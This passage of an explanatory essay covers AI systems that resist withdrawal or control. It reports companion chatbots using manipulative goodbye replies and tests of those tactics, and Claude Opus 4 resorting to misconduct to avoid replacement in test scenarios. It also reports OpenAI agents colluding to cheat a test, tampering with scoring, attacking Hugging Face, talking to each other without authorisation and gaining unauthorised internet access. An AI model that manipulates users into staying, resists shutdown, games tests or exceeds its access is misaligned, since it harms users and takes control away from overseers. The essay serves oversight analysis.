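The protests also influenced GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says user feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, along with new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If companies keep copying the traits that make customers protest a model's withdrawal, later systems may become harder to withdraw, even if nobody intends it. The new controls could counteract this, since people can also use them to make a model less warm.

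### Apps that answer a goodbye with a hook

Companion apps use a more direct method to make it harder for users to leave. The audit in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes across the five apps that used them. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies appeared after only four exchanges.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot either accepted the goodbye politely or used one of the tactics.

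| Chatbot's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Said it existed solely for the user and needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Said it had one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

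The hint about one more thing was by far the most effective of the five tactics, and the desperate plea was the least. According to participants' ratings of their own feelings, curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger helped explain why people sent extra messages after the other replies, often to object. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any tactic.

A household robot might therefore delay its owner longer by saying "Before you switch me off, there's something you should know about the boiler" than by saying it was afraid. A rule that let the robot report facts but not feelings wouldn't prevent this. Designers could require the robot to state the fact at once, so that the owner doesn't have to keep it running to find out.

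The experiment is a limited guide to machines that people know well. The researchers point out that fifteen minutes may be too short for guilt to develop. Many people who kept talking also still meant to leave. In a sample of 250 such conversations, about 43% of people replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

Customers may not be put off by the most effective tactics. In another experiment, people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the desperate plea and 43 after the hint. A company that tracked only cancellations would have reason to drop the plea and keep the hint, which was more effective.

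### China's rules on humanlike services

China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services, issued by five government agencies, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted the rules. The rules limit how models may behave and hold providers liable for breaches, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

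Article 19, the provision most directly relevant to control, requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. An exit button alone probably won't be enough. In the experiment on goodbyes, people stayed even though a prominent "End Conversation" button appeared right after the chatbot's reply.

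The rules are too new to know how well they work. Researchers could repeat the goodbye audit on Chinese apps and compare the results with those for similar apps elsewhere, though differences between the apps would complicate the comparison.

### Making retirement easier for the model

Anthropic has tried to reduce the problems that retiring a model can cause for users and for the model itself. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, its aversion to shutdown led to misconduct.

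Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement and included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models.

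Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still access it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model's responses expressed peace with its retirement but also a wish to keep sharing its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a place to publish weekly essays. Staff review the essays and can veto them. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows with each one.

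The off-switch calculation shows how such a promise might help. In the copper-pan example, a robot whose aversion to being off is 60 scrubs the pan without asking. If half of that aversion comes from the prospect of never running again, a promise to restore the robot could lower it to 30, and the robot would then wait for its owner's decision.

The promise works only if the robot believes it. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers may depend on how much it trusts the company and whether it thinks the interview is legitimate. A model that has learned that safety tests used invented threats of replacement may have reason to be suspicious. Calm answers in an interview are therefore weak evidence that the policy makes models safer. A better test would repeat the replacement scenarios, tell the model about the commitments in only half of the runs, and compare how often it misbehaved with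 and without that information.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't make the model harder to shut down, since stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. But the promise to keep them rules out permanent deletion, which a developer might want if a model proved dangerous and its weights were likely to be stolen. The promise would then conflict with the safety concern that partly motivated it.

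### Agents that exceeded their authority

The most serious losses of control in 2026 had no obvious connection with emotion. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated, without permission, to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. OpenAI paused training after the attack and again in September, after a research model gained unauthorised internet access.

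Fear of being switched off doesn't explain the July incident well, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs to help the others, although Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that first tried to delay. Ending a run isn't the same as losing the whole model, but these agents gave up their own chance of success for a shared project. The attack might still have happened if engineers had removed all self-preservation from the agents. The investigators called the main model involved "highly-persistent", and customers usually want a model that persists at a task.

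The investigation can't rule out an emotion-like drive of another kind. Investigators studied what the agents wrote and did, and their published summary includes no measurements of emotion vectors. Some of the test problems were impossible, like the tasks that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector more active. OpenAI could look for a similar signal in the agents that cheated. If it found one, it would need to change the signal and see whether the cheating changed, to test whether the signal contributed to it.

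Investigators also saw only part of what happened. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and their agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one.

Emotion may have made the earlier failures easier to catch. When Bing insulted users or declared its love for them, they could see the messages and complain, and Microsoft responded within days. The OpenAI agents mostly wrote to each other. OpenAI later said that unauthorised communication among them had begun in May, two months before the attack. A company monitoring only for angry or desperate messages to users would have seen little sign of the problem.

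Attachment doesn't seem to have protected the agents either. OpenAI knew what it wanted to remove when customers objected to losing GPT-4o, whereas the difficulty with the agents was finding out what they were doing before they caused harm. Training people to ignore a robot's pleas would help with objections to a removal, but it wouldn't help people detect harmful behavior in time.

The two pauses show that OpenAI could still stop its systems once it decided to. Reports disagree about what prompted the second pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that OpenAI decided to pause just hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI later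 said that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start around 20 September, before the disclosure, which fits OpenAI's account that it was responding to the research model's unauthorised internet access.

Stopping all training is a crude form of control because it also halts work that the fault doesn't affect. OpenAI used the pause to restrict internet access and have teams of agents test its defences. The agents found several weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before restarting training.

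Outsiders can't yet confirm how much safer the systems are. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.
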